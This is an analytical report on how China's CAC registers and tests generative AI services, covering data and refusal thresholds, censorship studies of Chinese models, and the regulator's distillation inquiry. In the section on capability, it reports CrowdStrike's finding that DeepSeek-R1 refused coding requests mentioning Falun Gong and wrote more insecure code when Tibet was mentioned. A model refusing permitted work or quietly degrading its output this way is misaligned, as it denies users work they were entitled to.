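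Providers must pass a security assessment and register any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost every chatbot or image generator open to the public, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Companies need full registration if they develop their own model, change the weights of someone else's or run an open-weight model themselves, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* An app that only calls a registered model usually needs just a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

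The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Moonshot can train and test a new Kimi model without approval, and a bank can run a model for its own staff. The measures also don't apply to services for customers abroad, who provide most of MiniMax's revenue.

The exemption supports Recorded Future's view that the rules have little effect on frontier research. But a company that plans to sell a model in China still has to follow the rules on training data from the start, because training a frontier model once for research and again for the public would cost far too much.

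### Testing the data and the answers

The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out how providers should test a model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that helped draft it. An earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already required providers to submit a safety assessment when they registered.

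It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, which include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are types of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
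| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

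The provider draws the risky questions from a set of at least 2,000, which it must update every month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week.

The 90 percent requirement applies to what the model itself produces, before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to an uncensored model. It has to train the model to avoid prohibited answers. This helps explain why Chinese models often remain censored when people download them and run them abroad.

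The last test in the table limits how cautious a model can be. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refused to discuss China at all would fail.

Companies may not follow every part of the standard. In a note on its translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

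### Local and central review

The provincial CAC office reviews an application for full registration before the central office does. The whole process takes three to six months, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026). The company is a consultancy, so it has some interest in making registration sound difficult, but other accounts also describe a demanding process. ChinaTalk found that officials test large models directly over several rounds, whereas an older registration system for algorithms is mostly a formality.

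The CAC made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in these reviews, according to a July 2024 *Financial Times* article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Many of the test questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's summary. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

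Baidu opened its first chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users on 16 March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, five and a half months later. That gap is a rough upper limit on how long approval might have delayed the first chatbots, because Baidu probably spent some of the time improving the product.

A delay in approval does not necessarily slow research by the same amount. If approval took three months for every model, the Chinese public would get each model three months late, but a company could work on its next model while it waited. Its models would improve just as quickly unless the delay cost it revenue or user data that it needed for the next one.

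Updates also seem to take less time than first applications. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after a major update, but the standard does not itself require a new government review. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to users in October 2026, three months after it released Kimi K3. If K3.1 Pro had needed a separate review lasting three to six months, Moonshot would have had to submit it almost as soon as K3 came out.

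### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for companies that fail to stop prohibited content to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). Z.ai or MiniMax could easily pay that, so an order to suspend a service would be a much greater threat.

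Companies that offer AI companions must follow additional rules. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reported that the CAC was planning measures on AI that interacts like a person. The measures took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. A draft from December 2025 required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to conduct a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. These rules could affect MiniMax, which makes a popular companion app, but they have little to do with coding or research.

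The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a phone or other device, which must have its own keyword filter and be able to store safety logs. These requirements could discourage companies from putting AI on phones, although the CAC registered seven such services in July and August 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

Enforcement can also come in sudden campaigns. According to the Merits & Tree newsletter, in the first stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information. There were more than ten times as many of these products as fully registered services, so most were probably small apps rather than well-known chatbots. The National Development and Reform Commission said in July that it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could increase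 or reduce the regulatory burden.

### Staff, data and lost products

The tests themselves would take one reviewer only about 100 hours, at two minutes for each of 1,000 answers and one minute for each of 4,000 pieces of training data. Companies need many more people to write the questions, update the keywords and monitor the service. At least one person also has to approve each piece of data that a company uses to train a model to avoid prohibited answers.

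A large developer can still afford this work. Fifty full-time employees at Z.ai's average staff cost would cost $7.3 million a year, a little over 1 percent of what the company was spending on research and development in 2026. Fifty is an illustrative figure, but Z.ai could employ several times as many without greatly reducing its research. A start-up with 20 employees would find the same work much harder, so fewer people may try unusual product ideas.

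Removing training data could do more harm to the models. If more than 5 percent of the content from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer cannot use the source at all. If 6 percent of the posts on a forum break the rules, the developer would lose the other 94 percent too. Forums and news sites with frank political discussion are the most likely to exceed this limit, and they may also contain useful writing on other subjects.

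But the category includes pornography, violence and private information, much of which American developers also remove. Scientific papers, mathematics and computer code contain little that the CAC would object to, and they are the most useful text for training a model to reason and write programs. The damage to frontier models is therefore probably small, though nobody outside the companies knows how much data they discard.

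Foreign companies can wait much longer than Chinese ones to reach the market. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. Apple Intelligence completed registration for tablets and laptops in China only in November 2026, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple also had to find Chinese partners, so registration doesn't account for the whole delay. The delay may have benefited Chinese developers by giving them more time without an American competitor.

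### How much Chinese models censor

Many studies have measured censorship in Chinese models, mostly by asking political questions and counting refusals. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent.

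The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI software, found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 refused about 85 percent of 1,360 prompts, but the company had chosen subjects it expected the model to avoid. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three of China's main chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and none gave any information about him.

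Censorship can persist after another company retrains a model. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. This may put off some foreign customers, although Chinese open-weight models have become popular abroad.

Censored training data can also change a model's associations without causing it to refuse requests. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained simple language systems separately on Chinese Wikipedia and on Baidu Baike, its censored Chinese competitor. The system trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative words. This would matter much more to someone using a chatbot to learn about politics than to someone using it to write software.

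### Whether censorship makes the models less capable

The best evidence that censorship can damage a model's other abilities comes from tests that the American security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write many kinds of program, sometimes adding a detail irrelevant to the code. Without such details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 percent. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

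This is a real loss of ability, but it affects few users, because people asking for help with code are unlikely to mention Tibet or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike couldn't establish why the code got worse, but suggested that political training had accidentally taught the model to associate such words with bad behaviour.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tested the effect more broadly by removing R1's censorship. In February 2025 it identified about 300 subjects that R1 avoided, retrained the model on 40,000 prompts to answer questions about them, and released the result as R1 1776. R1 1776 scored about the same as the original on tests of reasoning and mathematics. This is some evidence that political training had not greatly weakened R1's reasoning, since undoing that training might otherwise have improved the scores.

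Perplexity's test can't measure the effect of text that DeepSeek left out of its training data, because retraining doesn't restore that text. To measure it, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the omitted text and one without. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with a frontier model, probably because it would be expensive and Chinese companies would have little to gain from publishing it.

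### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited people with knowledge of the matter. The inquiry followed a 10 September report in which Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of passing their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers for distillation.

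Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the CAC summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. Everything known about the inquiry comes from The Information's unnamed sources and one of its reporters, so the account is credible but not officially confirmed. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stronger action against distillation, so there is reason for some caution about its accusations too.

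The CAC's choice of companies suggests that it was more concerned about data leaving China than about distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and more than 12 million to DeepSeek. Yet the CAC focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to a reporter at The Information. The 2023 measures forbid providers from illegally passing users' questions to others, so the CAC would not need a new rule to punish providers that did so.

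A warning would do little harm, but a suspension could be very damaging. After the CAC began its security review of Didi in 2021, the company's ride-hailing app was missing from Chinese app stores for about 18 months. A chatbot company that couldn't add new users for that long would fall far behind its competitors. Beijing has good reasons not to suspend DeepSeek or Moonshot, since it wants both to compete with American companies. Moonshot was able to launch Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after news of the inquiry.

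The inquiry may still make Chinese developers afraid to send real users' questions abroad. Those questions are useful because they show what people want from a model. Developers could write their own instead, but that takes more work. Beijing would then be making distillation harder while American companies were also trying to block it.

### What facial recognition gained from political control

Political control can also help AI companies, and the best evidence comes from facial recognition. Chinese police forces buy a lot of this technology, and companies that work for them can get access to huge amounts of surveillance video. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, tests whether this access helps companies develop products for other customers.

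One study matched Chinese facial recognition companies with their government contracts and estimated how much video each police force could collect from the number of cameras it had. It then compared companies' output before and after a contract, in places with many cameras and places with few. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more data went on to develop substantially more commercial software. All the companies compared had won police contracts, so money and prestige alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

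*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same economists and Andrew Kao, examined the political motive more directly. It combined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of protests and other unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and the purchases seem to have made later protests smaller or rarer. In the two years after winning such contracts, companies produced about 49 percent more software products than before, including products for commercial customers.

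These studies show that repression and innovation can support each other, which many people had doubted. But they measure innovation by counting software products, and a company can release many products without making an important technical advance. The 49 percent figure also describes individual companies, so it doesn't mean that facial recognition as a whole improved that much.

The benefit probably carries over poorly to large language models. The police have the kind of data that facial recognition needs, and a program that finds a suspect in a crowd can also check who enters an office. Language models learn mostly from books, websites and computer code, which the state has no special ability to collect, and censorship reduces the supply. Government records such as court judgments and hospital files could help with specialised products but would add little to a model's ability to program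 or do mathematics.

The companies' histories also suggest that surveillance data was of little use for building language models. SenseTime was one of the main beneficiaries of the boom in facial recognition, yet it has not become one of China's leading developers of language models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai grew out of finance and universities rather than surveillance. However, MiniMax's founder had been an executive at SenseTime, so government demand for surveillance may have helped train people who later built language models.

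The rules also help Chinese companies, because the 2023 measures allow the authorities to block foreign services that don't comply. This leaves most of the domestic market to Chinese developers, though the rules are only part of the reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve users in mainland China anyway. The protection is less valuable than it might be because Chinese users pay so little for chatbots.

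### Approved services and the pace of releases

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has approved services more quickly every year. The figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| End of | Services with full registration | Average added per month since the previous date |
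|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

By the end of October 2026, local offices had also registered 955 apps that use approved models. Given this many registrations, it is unlikely that officials are blocking the industry.

Registration totals are weaker evidence about frontier models. Many registered services are versions of the same few models. In Beijing, for example, companies made 109 of 201 registered models by fine-tuning ones that were already registered, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*. The totals also leave out rejected applications and products that companies abandoned before applying. They don't show how long companies waited for approval, since approvals would rise even in a slow system if enough companies applied.

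The pace of releases suggests that registration and censorship do not explain much of China's lag. Moonshot alone released three notable models between January and October 2026. If the rules were a major cause, there should have been longer gaps between these models, or between finishing a model and releasing it. The people who told Reuters about the delay to Z.ai's next model blamed American measures, not the CAC.

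Their silence is not conclusive, because Chinese employees can criticise Washington much more safely than their own regulator. Companies may also have learned to plan for the tests so well that the delay no longer appears in their schedules. But a delay that companies can plan for is much less harmful than a shortage of chips, which they can't overcome by starting earlier.

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois passed an AI safety law in July. Neither state tests a chatbot's political answers before the public can use it. China's rules are clearly the heavier burden on a company launching a product, but they probably delay an established developer's release of an improved model by weeks rather than months, and they have very little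 effect on its research.
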